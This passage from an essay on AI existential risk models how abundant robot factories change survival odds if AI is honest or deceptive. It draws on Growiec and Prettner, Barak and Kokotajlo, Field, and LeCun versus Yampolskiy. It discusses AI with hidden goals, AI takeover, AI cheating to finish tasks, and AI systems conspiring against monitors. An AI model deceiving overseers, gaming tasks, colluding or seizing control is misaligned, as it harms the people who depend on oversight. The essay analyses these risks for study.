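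If honest and deceptive AI are equally likely, the average chance of survival falls from 87.3 per cent with few machines to 83.7 per cent with many. Abundance improves survival only if the chance of deception is below about 15 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on how much the machines help a deceptive AI. If they raised its chance of causing extinction only from 20 to 22 per cent, abundance would improve survival as long as the chance of deception was below about 66 per cent.

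All the numbers behind the table are guesses. Forecasts give at least a rough idea of w and b, but the probability of deception and the rise from 20 to 30 per cent are much harder to estimate, because nobody has a reliable test for hidden goals and no society has had machines like these.

Setting the risk from honest AI at zero is also too optimistic, because an AI that began with good goals could become dangerous later. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner count this as a separate route to disaster. If an AI that had taken control had a 10 per cent chance of having started with bad goals, and otherwise a 10 per cent chance of going wrong later, the total risk would be 19 per cent.

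### How much risk plenty is worth

Some people might accept a lower chance of survival in exchange for great wealth. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much extinction risk a planner acting for everyone should accept if AI takeover raised economic growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. They discount future wellbeing by 3 per cent a year. The answer again depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the planner should accept up to about a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction, but if γ is 2, the limit is about one in 100,000.

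The second figure depends on an extreme assumption. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to stay alive, so with a γ of 2 they already have almost all the wellbeing that consumption can provide. If people consumed only seven times the minimum, as Jones's formula implies, the same calculation would give a limit of about 8 per cent. The case for extreme caution is therefore weaker than the second figure suggests, though even 8 per cent is below many estimates of the danger.

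Their estimates of the value of safety are very high even with a γ of 1. The planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because with growth of 30 per cent a year the remaining eighth would equal today's consumption within about seven years.

By these standards, losing 3.6 percentage points of survival in exchange for abundance could be acceptable or absurd, depending on γ and how consumption is measured. But Growiec and Prettner's calculation, like Jones's, leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI. Being willing to accept the risk also would not make extinction less likely.

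### Disagreements that change the answer

Whether abundance helps depends most directly on whether AI will deceive people, which Barak and Kokotajlo disagree about. Barak thinks current AI fails in ways related to its task, such as cheating to finish it, and doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If this continues, one AI system can monitor another without the two conspiring, and people should see warning signs before anything worse develops. He accepts that more capable AI could be different. Kokotajlo expects that under present conditions AI would more likely than not turn on people. Using the numbers in the four-case table, abundance would reduce the chance of survival if Kokotajlo is right and could improve it if Barak is right.

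In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts to find out what divides them. According to Growiec and Prettner's summary, one camp sees AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The first camp would see more machines as mostly good for humanity's chances of survival, and the second would see them as mostly bad.

Some people who fear AI the most have less reason to fear abundant machines. If a superintelligent system could take over just as easily with few machines, perhaps by designing its own tiny ones, more factories would add little to its power. Suppose abundance raised a deceptive AI's chance of causing extinction only from 20 to 21 per cent. The chance of survival with deceptive AI would then rise slightly, from 77.6 to 77.8 per cent, because abundance would also reduce the risks from war and pandemics. Abundance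 is most dangerous if AI is deceptive but needs a large industrial base to take over.

The answer also depends on whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues compare the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how quickly more dangerous abilities will arrive and whether people will get a second chance after a serious mistake. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each new danger, as they have with earlier technologies. If he is right, robot factories could quickly build defences once people noticed a problem. But if Yampolskiy is right, the first serious failure might already be irreversible, and having more machines would make it harder to contain.
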